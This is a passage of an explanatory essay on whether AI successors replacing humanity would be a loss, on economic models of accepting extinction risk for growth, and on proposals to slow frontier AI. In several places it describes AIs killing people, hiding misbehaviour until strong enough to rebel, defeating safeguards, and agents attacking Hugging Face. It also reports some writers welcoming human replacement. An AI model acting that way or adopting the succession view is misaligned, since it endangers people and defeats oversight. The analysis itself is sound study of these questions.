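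Hanson doesn't deny that unrestrained competition could take civilisation somewhere people would dislike. He thinks this is true of continuing change in general, so AI isn't the fundamental problem, and he is willing to consider whether the world should have central powers to control such change. But earlier changes, however unwelcome, still needed people to carry them out. If Kulveit's argument is right, companies and ministries that keep a person in charge of important decisions should increasingly lose ground to those that don't. People can check whether this is happening while there is still time to act.

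## If AIs took our place, would that be a loss?

Some people would welcome AIs as humanity's successors even if humans then died out. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would outgrow people as children outgrow their parents. He expected people to live off the machines' work for a time and then fade away. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

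Richard Sutton, who received computer science's highest prize, the Turing Award, in March 2025, also compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* credits the phrase "cheerful apocalyptics" to the writer David A. Price.

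Such people are still rare. A 2026 Vox article, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, describes a September 2025 symposium in New York on how to build a "worthy successor". When a former member of Congress said he wanted AI to remain a tool, the organiser replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Whether AIs taking our place would be a loss depends on whether they would have experiences such as pleasure and pain, whether they would pursue anything worthwhile, and whether killing or robbing living people is wrong regardless of what follows. Succession could go well in one of these respects and badly in another. For example, joyful, creative AIs might take over by massacring people, or people might retire in comfort and leave the universe to machines that feel nothing.

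### AIs as descendants

Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay in Quillette, that AIs would literally be our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape their behaviour and that of their descendants. He says most of these have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. People learn their language, religion and manners, for example, rather than inheriting them biologically. AI companies are now teaching their models to value friendship, humour, law and democracy, and Hanson expects those models to pass much of this on when they help build new ones.

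He doesn't claim that AIs would keep our values. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, also from 2023, he expects early AIs to share many of our values, because companies will design them to do people's jobs and to be comfortable to work with. While AIs remain a small part of the economy, their values will probably change along with ours. Once AIs dominate it, their values will keep changing, but with less influence from people.

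Hanson compares building AIs to settling space. He thinks it would be a mistake to stop people from leaving the Earth out of fear that those in space might one day outnumber those at home and kill them. The people in space don't exist yet, and they would be our descendants just as much as the people on Earth. But settlers would have human brains, so we could be fairly confident that they would feel pain and love their children. We have much less reason to be confident of this about an AI.

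He also argues that natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post, objects that selection shaped our instincts largely through DNA, and an AI carries none of ours. Even if AIs do count as descendants, what selection favours isn't automatically good. Few people think contraception is wrong because selection doesn't favour it.

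Hanson has acknowledged that people can choose how much to care about this. In a passage quoted in *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values*, he describes two extremes. One person endorses every accident that shaped her values. The other cares only about helping her descendants keep winning at natural selection, and treats the rest of her character as an error. Most people are somewhere in between, since they would still love music even if it did nothing for their descendants. The evolutionary argument should persuade only people close to the second extreme.

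His better argument is that human values were never going to stay as they are, so people are wrong to compare a future of AIs with one in which they do. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* (2023) assumes that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that all three will probably change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. If so, our human descendants would soon hold values we dislike, and would be more powerful than us, even if nobody built an advanced AI.

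In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson adds that descendants have always become strong enough to win most conflicts with their living ancestors, and have changed their values even when their ancestors objected. To prevent this, he says, ancestors would need powers over their descendants that no generation has ever had.

### How quickly values fade

Suppose each generation keeps 90% of the values of the one before. After *n* generations, 0.9^*n* of the original values remain, which is about 12% after twenty. The last column of the table shows what happens if biology permanently fixes 40% of human values and only the other 60% can change.

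| Generations | Values left if all can change | Values left if biology fixes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 94% |
| 5 | 59% | 75% |
| 10 | 35% | 61% |
| 20 | 12% | 47% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 40% |

If a generation takes 30 years, twenty generations take 600. At fifty times the speed they would take 12 years, but the same 12% would remain. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson says he isn't sure why he should care about clock time rather than how much the creatures involved live through. This seems right for judging how good the distant future will be, but speed matters a great deal to people alive during the change. Each person would see only two or three generations of change if it took 600 years, but if it took 12, one person would see almost everything her society cared about disappear, and might not have time to protect her savings or her rights. Hanson concedes that rapid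 cultural change would make it less certain that older minds could retire peacefully on their investments.

The calculation treats every change as a loss. Somebody in 1700 who approved of slavery would count its abolition as part of the missing 88%, while we count it as progress. But our approval isn't strong evidence that values have improved. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), Hanson points out that a change in values usually comes at the end of a fight between factions, and the winners then tell everyone why they should be happy with the result.

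The calculation also doesn't distinguish changes people would accept after careful thought from changes they would never accept. In a 2024 essay on AI and control, Carlsmith gives the example of Aristotle, who defended slavery but might have agreed that it was wrong if somebody had explained why. In that case, abolition fulfilled his deeper values rather than replacing them. If seven out of ten changes were like this, each generation would lose only 3% of what the previous one would value on reflection, and 54% would remain after twenty generations.

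Hanson can't take much comfort from this, because he thinks reason has only modestly influenced how values change. Carlsmith thinks this is a problem for Hanson's whole argument. If the ancient Greeks would be horrified by our values even after careful thought, this suggests we would be horrified by our descendants' values too. That would be a reason to try to influence the future more, since anyone who cares about the future should want to avoid a horrifying one.

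Hanson can reply that we are glad the Greeks didn't force us to stay like them. But Carlsmith observes that nearly any creature is glad to have been created with its own values instead of different ones. Even beings that wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad we hadn't interfered with their creation. A better test is whether the Greeks, after learning and thinking about our world, would be glad they had let it happen.

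The arithmetic also leaves out consent. Human values change through the decisions of millions of parents, teachers, voters and writers. Children have little say in how adults raise them, but they can argue with their parents and reject what they learned. A few companies are choosing the first values of AIs, and most people who would have to live with the results have no part in the choice.

### Losing one value

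In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky welcomes the idea of a galaxy full of successors whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand. But he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if its inhabitants inherit human values in detail. Otherwise he expects the future to contain almost nothing of worth.

One of his examples is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value but no desire to avoid repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy but not care whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, but no discovery or friend would exist. A third might pursue real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy them.

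Yudkowsky has compared this to dialling a phone number. A caller who gets nine of the ten digits right doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the person they wanted. On this view, the percentages in the table are misleading, because losing the wrong 10% could be as bad as losing everything.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind can be intelligent without valuing novelty, because it needs to explore only until it finds a good enough option. Someone choosing restaurants for a thousand dinners might try twenty places and then eat the same meal at the best one 980 times. People would get tired of the meal. They want variety for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as an accident of how humans evolved.

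If value is this fragile, human descendants might lose it too. Suppose a good future needs ten separate values, and each has a 99% chance of surviving any one generation. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten last for twenty generations is about 13%. Hanson makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, saying their argument "proves way too much" because it would apply to any descendants whom selection or training had changed.

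The thesis may also exaggerate how much of the future one mistake would ruin. *On the fragility of values* distinguishes between leaving a human value out of an AI's goals and adding something else to them. Suppose an AI cares equally about human flourishing and paperclips, and the benefit it gets from each is the square root of the resources it devotes to it. It will split its resources evenly, and people will get about 71% of the flourishing they would have had if it had devoted everything to them. If flourishing isn't among its goals at all, they may get nothing. The first result depends on each extra paperclip mattering less to the AI than the last; if each mattered just as much, the AI might devote very little to people. It also depends on somebody having defined human flourishing correctly, which is where the original problem arises.

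*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead to importantly different results when something optimises for them to an extreme degree. Ordinary people and companies can't optimise the world that hard, because others get in their way. If many AIs and people with different values shared power, none of them could devote the whole future to a single experience. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most worrying when one AI, or a group of AIs with very similar values, can do as it likes.

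### Biology and the limits of change

A doomer can answer Hanson's charge by saying that human values have never been free to change in every direction. People's brains develop in much the same way everywhere, so nearly everyone feels pain, forms friendships and gets bored. Each new generation learns its culture with a brain like this, so a culture that required parents not to care about their children would have to overcome the same resistance every time.

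These limits leave cultures plenty of room to differ. Vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are more similar to India's. Societies have also disagreed about slavery, war and nearly everything to do with sex and religion. Hanson thinks culture makes people almost as changeable as AIs, and he expects genetic engineering and direct changes to the brain to weaken biological limits.

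But the values in Yudkowsky's examples aren't the ones that differ most between cultures. No society has lost the ability to feel pleasure or become content to repeat one moment forever. Biology seems to protect those basic features even as culture changes much else. This makes ordinary human drift less dangerous than the calculation with ten values implied, and it is the best reason for treating AI descendants differently from human ones. The protection would disappear if people redesigned their own brains as freely as companies redesign AIs.

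An AI has no body or childhood to pull its values back towards ours. Its developers can remove a trait between one model and the next, and nothing in its hardware will restore it. Training on human writing does pull its values somewhat towards ours, because an AI must learn a lot about what people care about to predict what they write. But it can learn what people value without sharing those values, as Yudkowsky argued about training in general.

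Commercial pressure also pushes AIs toward being pleasant to people. A reader commenting on a copy of Hanson's essay quotes a comparison with dogs, which breeders have selected for friendliness to people. Companies similarly withdraw chatbots that insult their customers. The comparison gives some reason to expect pleasant AIs as long as people decide which ones to build. But by Hanson's account that period would end, because he expects AIs to keep changing after they dominate the economy.

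AIs' values might also change less than people's. People can't copy their values into their children, but an AI can copy its own files without error. If an AI wanted its successors to share its goals, it might preserve those goals for millions of years. Hanson's comparison with humanity, whose values drift, would then no longer apply, and much would depend on whether the first powerful AIs had good values, because bad ones might be permanent.

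### Would doomers trust other people?

Hanson suspects that prejudice explains much of the fear of AI. He says people who worry about AIs tend to "other" them, treating them as an alien group and so expecting the worst of them. In his view, people evolved to favour their own side in conflicts between human factions, and they wrongly apply that instinct to AIs. He admits that being on the autistic spectrum probably makes him more tolerant of unusual ways of thinking, but he doesn't think this makes him wrong.

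Carlsmith takes the charge of prejudice seriously but denies that all fear of difference is prejudice. If Bob likes to murder people, his neighbours have good reason to fear him and to stop him from getting power. He adds that committed doomers such as Yudkowsky don't mind that AIs are made of silicon, and are generally happy to care about the welfare of digital minds. He also thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will have values like ours because companies will train them to fit into the economy. An AI could behave as it was trained to without sharing our values, just as an actor can play a loyal servant without being loyal.

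*The Memetics of AI Successionism* makes a similar accusation against people who welcome succession. It argues that thinking about AI risks is painful, so people will be drawn to ideologies that present humanity's replacement as good, heroic or inevitable. Both accounts may be partly true as psychology. But people sometimes believe true things for bad reasons, so neither account shows whether the AIs would be good successors.

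Carlsmith also argues that if value is fragile, so that small differences in values lead to very different futures under extreme optimisation, doomers should worry about other humans too. Two friends might agree about almost everything, except that one thinks only pleasure matters in the end and the other cares more about achievement. They might give to the same charities on ordinary incomes, but if they had a galaxy each, the first might fill hers with blissful minds that never do anything, and the second might fill his with artists who struggle for centuries. Each could regard the other's galaxy as mostly wasted.

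Yudkowsky hoped that people would agree much more if they knew more and thought longer, but nobody can yet test this. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, say it is far from obvious that AIs should follow human preferences at all, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. If people wouldn't agree on reflection, then no single future fits "human values", and anyone trying to give an AI human values still has to choose whose.

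A doomer could accept all this and still prefer a stranger's values to an AI's. A galaxy shaped by the stranger's values might be only half as good as her ideal, but that would still be much better than a galaxy of paperclips. Her preference would then depend on how much AI values would differ from ours. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should let AIs take over. He thinks a desire to protect the future can become a desire to own it, so the discomfort many of us feel about controlling future people's values is worth keeping when we think about controlling AIs.

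### What would make a good successor?

In a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Christiano calls an AI a good successor if it would be reasonable to hand the universe over to it. This standard is much more demanding than deserving sympathy. A dog, for example, deserves sympathy but shouldn't be put in charge of a country.

Christiano thinks people are too quick to compare AIs to children, when it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations. Optimists imagine our artificial children spreading through space and making strange new art, but we could equally imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. He doesn't think either comparison can settle the question. He also warns that companies will be able to design AIs that people find sympathetic, so our sympathy for an AI is weak evidence that it would be a good successor.

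Yet he thinks some AIs with goals of their own might be good successors, and that it would be very useful to know which. Companies may find it too hard to make an AI do exactly what people want. If they could instead build one whose own goals were good, humanity would have another way to avoid a worthless future. This would not by itself protect the people alive when the AI took over.

Matthew Barnett, who used to work at Epoch AI, sets a lower standard. He argues that unaligned AIs may be about as good as the average human successor, judged by the total welfare they produce. Most people don't try to produce as much welfare as possible. Somebody who earns $50,000 might give 2% to charity and spend the rest on herself and her family. An AI that faithfully served her would buy her a bigger house, while an unaligned AI would buy things for itself. If she and the unaligned AI can both enjoy what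 they get, Barnett sees no strong reason to think her spending adds more to total welfare. He later founded a company with Erdil and Besiroglu to automate work, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

Barnett is right that it would be unfair to compare the average AI with an ideal human. But a small minority of altruists may matter more than the average. Suppose 1% of humanity's wealth belongs to people who want as much welfare in the universe as possible, and their spending produces a thousand times as much welfare per dollar as ordinary spending. That 1% would produce about ten times as much welfare as the other 99%. So whichever group had slightly more such altruists, humans or AIs, could produce a far better future. Nobody knows which group that would be. Companies train AIs on a great deal of human moral writing and reward them for being helpful, but they don't usually train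 them to care about distant strangers for their own sake.

### Would anybody be there to enjoy it?

Barnett's argument fails if AIs have no experiences, because an AI that feels nothing is no better off for getting what it wants. Hanson thinks joy is probably common among minds. Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could feel joy if people carefully designed it to, but don't expect this to happen by default. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) allows that some digital minds might be sentient or have other claims to moral status.

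One of Hanson's readers suggests that he and the doomers talk past each other because they picture different futures. Hanson pictures AIs with unfamiliar values and ways of thinking, while his opponents picture a process without any conscious beings. The reader asks what we should think of a future in which automated factories keep building self-driving Teslas but no humans exist. Someone who imagines that future will naturally find Hanson's appeal to tolerance irrelevant.

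*AI is Acceleration* admits that we know very little about which physical systems are conscious. Hanson replies that people already take this risk when they change their bodies, diets and surroundings, and that AI only makes the changes bigger and faster. The difference in size seems important, because we infer that other people have feelings partly from how closely their brains resemble ours. A new diet leaves that resemblance intact, but a computer program may lack it entirely. Asking the program doesn't help much, because an AI that has learned from human writing can describe happiness whether or not it feels any.

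Suppose there is a 50% chance that AIs would have experiences, and that if they did, their future would be worth 80% as much as a human one. If a future without experiences is worth nothing, the expected value of the AI future is 40% of the human one. The actual value, though, would be either 80% or zero, because the universe would contain either a great deal of happiness or none. If AIs had no experiences, there might be nobody left to notice the mistake once humans were gone.

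### People who are already alive

Someone could be certain that AIs would be happy and wise and still object to their killing eight billion people. Carlsmith treats murder as a problem separate from whether the future will be good. When a reporter asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA. That is a reasonable point about the survival of a species, but people don't usually think murder is wrong because it destroys DNA. Most would think it just as wrong to kill someone whose DNA had been preserved.

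Moravec's scenario, in which humanity fades away peacefully, is easier to defend. If people chose to have fewer children over several centuries while AIs supported them, nobody would have to die early or lose any property. Hanson also hopes for a peaceful change, because he expects law to protect people. But he thinks human descendants might rob and kill earlier generations too, and asks readers how sure they are that AIs would be more likely to. Adult children have been stronger than their elderly parents throughout history and have rarely killed them, but we have no such record for AIs stronger than people.

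People can also wrong AIs. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson says the strict control that doomers want over digital minds looks a lot like slavery to him. This is a serious objection if the AIs already exist, have experiences and want to be free, but it is much weaker against choosing carefully which AIs to create. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. If somebody diverts the boulder towards another button, which creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, they haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

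The table shows how each writer approaches the three questions.

| Writer | Would AIs have experiences? | Would they pursue things of worth? | Must they spare living people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | probably | probably, though their values would change | expects law to protect people |
| Yudkowsky | possible, but not by default | almost certainly not | yes, but expects them to kill everyone |
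| Carlsmith | takes the possibility seriously | doubts that doing human jobs is enough | yes, whatever their values |
| Christiano | not enough to make a good successor | depends on the AI | not his main question |
| Barnett | probably | about as much as the average human | separate from his argument about total welfare |
| Moravec and Sutton | not the centre of their case | yes, as our children | Moravec expects a peaceful decline |

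The verdict also depends on whose welfare counts. Some people think we should judge an outcome only by how it affects those who already exist. Others think all welfare counts equally, whoever has it and whenever they live. Suppose that if humans stayed in charge, the future would contain 1,000 units of welfare, one of which would belong to people alive today. AIs "flourish" if they have as much welfare as future humans would have had.

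| What happens | Loss if only people alive today count | Loss if all welfare counts alike |
|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone and feel nothing | 100% | 100% |
| AIs kill everyone and flourish | 100% | 0.1% |
| People retire in comfort, and the AIs that replace them feel nothing | none | 99.9% |
| People retire in comfort, and the AIs that replace them flourish | none | none |

Both ways of counting have an uncomfortable result. Counting only people alive today implies that it wouldn't matter if the universe were empty after they had lived out their lives, although many people care about what happens after their deaths. Counting all welfare alike implies that killing everyone would be a small loss if the killers went on to flourish, and a slight improvement if they turned out to be 1% happier than our descendants would have been. Most people would reject that conclusion, because they think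 killing someone wrongs that person and no amount of happiness for others can make up for it. They could agree with Hanson that AIs might be worthy descendants and still insist that AIs not take our place by killing us.

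## Is faster growth worth a risk of extinction, and would slowing AI help?

When American officials decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value each life it should save at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Charles Jones has used the same reasoning to ask what risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for the growth AI might bring.

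### When to switch the machine off

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer for every year a society runs it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Since running the AI for a year adds 10%, the society should run it. If the risk were 2% a year, the loss would be equivalent to 12% of consumption, and the society should switch the AI off immediately.

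The society shouldn't run the AI forever, even at a 1% risk of extinction. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and they would give up more dollars for another year of life. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from the risk then equals the gain from growth.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, utility (a measure of how well off people are) is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With a coefficient of 1, the society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a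 half years, which would make people 57% richer at a 4% risk of extinction.

Jones says that he made up the annual risks of 1% and 2%, so a government can't use these results to decide when to stop. But they show that economists who expect weak links to hold growth down have less reason to accept the risk. If running the AI added only 3% a year, the highest annual risk worth taking would fall from about 1.7% to 0.5%. A sceptic about growth can still favour building AI quickly, but only by also arguing that the danger is small.

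### A single gamble

A simplified version, which is not Jones's own model, shows why risk aversion makes such a difference. Suppose AI either multiplies everybody's consumption by ten at once and for good, or kills everyone at once. Let today's consumption be 1, let a year of life at that level be worth 6, and let marginal utility (the value of a small amount of extra consumption) be 1. Death counts as zero. The utility of consuming *c* is then

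- 6 + ln *c* with logarithmic utility
- 7 − 1/*c* with risk aversion of 2

After a tenfold rise in consumption, utility is 8.3 under the first formula and 6.9 under the second. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by the new utility is more than the current utility of 6. People with logarithmic utility should therefore accept a risk of up to about 28%, and people with risk aversion of 2 up to about 13%.

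The second group should never accept much more than that. Their utility is already 6 and can't rise above 7, however rich they become, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only one in seven, or about 14%. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling. A millionfold rise in consumption would justify a 70% risk, and infinite consumption any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and economists usually assume risk aversion above 1.

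Jones's fuller model also has a single risk at the start, but growth then takes time. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case. His own figures in the first column use a coefficient of 1.01, which makes utility almost logarithmic.

| What AI brings if people survive | Logarithmic or nearly so | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified example: ten times the consumption | 28% | 13% | 8% |
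| Jones: growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Jones: infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Jones: growth of 10%, and half the mortality | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 2, Jones's limit on the extinction risk worth taking for infinite consumption is exactly half the 14% in the simplified example. This is because people in his model would keep getting 2% richer a year even without AI, and at his discount rate, that growth would eventually provide half of the benefit.

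### Why longer lives change the answer

The last row of the table is much higher because extra years of life keep their value, while extra consumption is worth less the more a person already has. If AI doubled life expectancy and did nothing else, a person who valued every year equally should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%.

Jones assumes that AI might cut mortality from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With risk aversion of 2, this increases the acceptable risk of extinction from 4.9% to 29%. The acceptable risk stays below 50% mainly because his model gives less weight to later years.

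So the best argument for accepting a large risk is that AI could find new medical cures. But only cures that require the dangerous AI should count. If safer, more specialised systems could find most cures, or if clinical trials delayed them for decades, the acceptable risk would be closer to 5% than to 29%.

In Jones's model, caring more about the distant future can justify either extreme caution about AI or accepting a very high risk of extinction, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. If AI brings wealth but no medical gains, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because those generations would live longer too.

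### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. It first compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

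At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger would arrive within 20 years, people could reasonably spend over 5% of GDP a year to remove it completely. But safety research may not remove it completely, so Jones also has to assume how well the spending works.

In his main case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1%, although it is zero in a third of them. These figures count only people alive now. If they also cared about one future generation as large as their own, optimal spending in the main case would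 be 29.5%.

These recommendations look too high for the assumptions behind them. Giving up a year's GDP would cost $85,000 a person and reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. The larger answer in the March 2025 draft seems to come from counting the sacrifice for only one year, when people would have to make it for ten years.

Spending 1% of GDP, which Jones thinks is justified in most of his scenarios, is easier to defend. Over ten years it would cost about $8,500 a person, so it would be worth paying if it lowered the risk by 0.085 percentage points. To achieve that, research would have to remove about a twelfth of the risk if the risk is 1%, or less than a hundredth if it is 10%, which is close to Carlsmith's revised estimate.

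In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, without giving special weight to future generations. They think this matters politically because an argument based on all future people would require extreme sacrifices that democratic governments can't ask of their citizens.

### Learning while adopting

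In Jones's model, society accepts or rejects a known risk. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a society that doesn't know how harmful a technology is but can find out by using it. They conclude that the society should adopt the technology gradually, usually starting slowly and speeding up later.

Suppose AI would bring each of 100 industries $1 billion a year, but there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault that would cost every industry using it $10 billion in the first year. If all the industries adopt it immediately, they gain $100 billion, but their expected loss is $200 billion. If one industry tries it first, it gains $1 billion and its expected loss is $2 billion. If a year passes without trouble, the other 99 can adopt it safely and gain $99 billion a year.

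Faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. If a more productive AI can also do proportionally more damage, doubling every figure in the example doubles the expected loss from adopting it everywhere at once. Companies left to themselves will adopt it too quickly when other people bear some of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that setting the same rule for every industry would help but usually wouldn't fully solve the problem.

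Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many situations, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. This is persuasive for harms a company can afford to pay for, but a company worth $500 billion can't pay for $2 trillion of damage, and nobody can sue after an extinction.

Gradual adoption has a similar weakness. A trial in one industry won't reveal much if the AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to rebel, and can't protect people if the AI does its damage before any industry adopts it.

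### What the calculations leave out

The models give most weight to people alive now. Jones's main spending estimate gives future people no weight, and *The A.I. Dilemma* discounts them so that people living a century from now count about 14% as much as people today. Counting future people fully would usually strengthen the case for caution, except where AI lengthens lives or where AI successors would have lives as good as those of future people.

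Models that measure only survival and consumption can also miss much of what people want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, objects that they largely leave out health, relationships, meaning and control over one's own life. In Jones's model, a future in which people lived in luxury but had permanently lost power to AIs would count as a complete success, but Carlsmith would consider it an existential catastrophe.

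The models also leave out disagreements between people. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average amount should accept a risk of about 26% for a tenfold gain, while someone who consumes five times the average should accept less than 3%. Extinction would kill both, so neither can choose a level of risk without imposing it on the other.

A more serious problem is that Jones treats the risk as a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison with a roll of dice because the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI while safety research reduces the danger. The essay *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause to Jones's model. Its results, which the author corrected after a coding error, favour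 a pause in some cases.

Amodei goes further and says that the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but this success is weaker evidence about systems that could understand and defeat those safeguards.

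Finally, the models assume that somebody can choose for everyone. Suppose an AI company with 5,000 employees can earn $100 billion by taking a 0.1% risk of killing everybody. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $50 million for its employees but $3.4 trillion for the 340 million people in the United States. The company therefore gains by going ahead even though the country loses. Jones recognises the problem and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research.

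In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei himself now says that self-regulation isn't enough.

### Waiting for the systems to exist

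Hanson has argued that most useful work on controlling advanced AI has to wait until the systems exist. He reasons that engineers can't do much to fix the faults of a machine whose design they don't know, and that society will be richer and better informed later. This advice suits the gradual transition he expects, but it would fail if a system became dangerous within weeks of anyone being able to study it.

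Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly agrees with Hanson about the past. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the extra time well. The models of that year could hardly plan or deceive, so studying them to learn about advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks current models are worth studying because they can do both. If Amodei is right, Hanson's reason for waiting applies much less now. Hanson can answer that AIs able to run the economy still don't exist and may work very differently from current models.

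Governments have the same timing problem. *Radical Optionality* observes that early laws may be badly designed and hard to change, while late ones may come after the chance to control AI has gone. It recommends that governments build their ability to regulate now, before deciding on every rule. This would make sense whether progress takes two years or thirty, because officials who can inspect an AI company will be useful either way.

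### Amodei's slowdown

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI's help with AI research had sharply sped up progress since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of AIs could behave. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

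An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He also wants to keep China from taking the lead, and supports restricting its access to advanced chips (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

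In November Amodei proposed a law that, according to Diario TI, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved equally, though Amodei didn't propose specific levels. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but that its own waiting period is only 14 days. A company that waits alone risks losing its lead, so it has a reason to wait for less time than it wants the law to require of every company.

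A waiting period between generations of models would have the most effect in an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a waiting period, developers could build an unlimited number of generations within two years. A 90-day wait would limit them to about four a year, however capable the models became, and a 14-day wait would limit them to 26.

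But the rule would limit only the number of generations, not how much better each one was. A company might also divide a large improvement into pieces too small to count as a much more capable model, and a rival outside the law's reach could ignore the rule. Amodei's plan therefore depends on progress being slow enough for 90 days of testing to reveal each generation's dangers, and on the leading countries applying similar rules.

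### Would a few extra years matter?

In November 2026, Noah Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, that slowing AI progress can't deal with an intelligence explosion. If AI can become capable enough to cause one, he argues, it eventually will. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks alignment research would fall behind almost immediately once the explosion began, and that only a complete halt could prevent the explosion. He doesn't believe anyone could achieve a halt, because the competitive advantage of continuing would be too great.

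The value of a two-year delay depends on how much people can reduce the risk in that time. Suppose safe AI would cut mortality from 1% a year to 0.5%, as in Jones's example. An extra 0.5% or so of people would then die in each year of delay. For people alive now, the delay would be worth it if each year lowered the risk of extinction by somewhat more than half a percentage point, because they would also lose income. The delay would clearly be worth it if a year's research reduced the risk from 10% to 9%, but would only lead to more deaths if the research achieved nothing.

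Smith also argues that steady progress may be about as dangerous as an explosion, because at the present pace AI would surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years anyway. He is probably right that the doomers' argument doesn't depend on an explosion. But he also accepts that if progress is steady, slowing it might let alignment research catch up. If he is right on both points, governments have a reason to slow AI down. His objection to pacing is strongest if an explosion is likely, and the published estimates of how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement don't yet show that one is likely.

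### A halt

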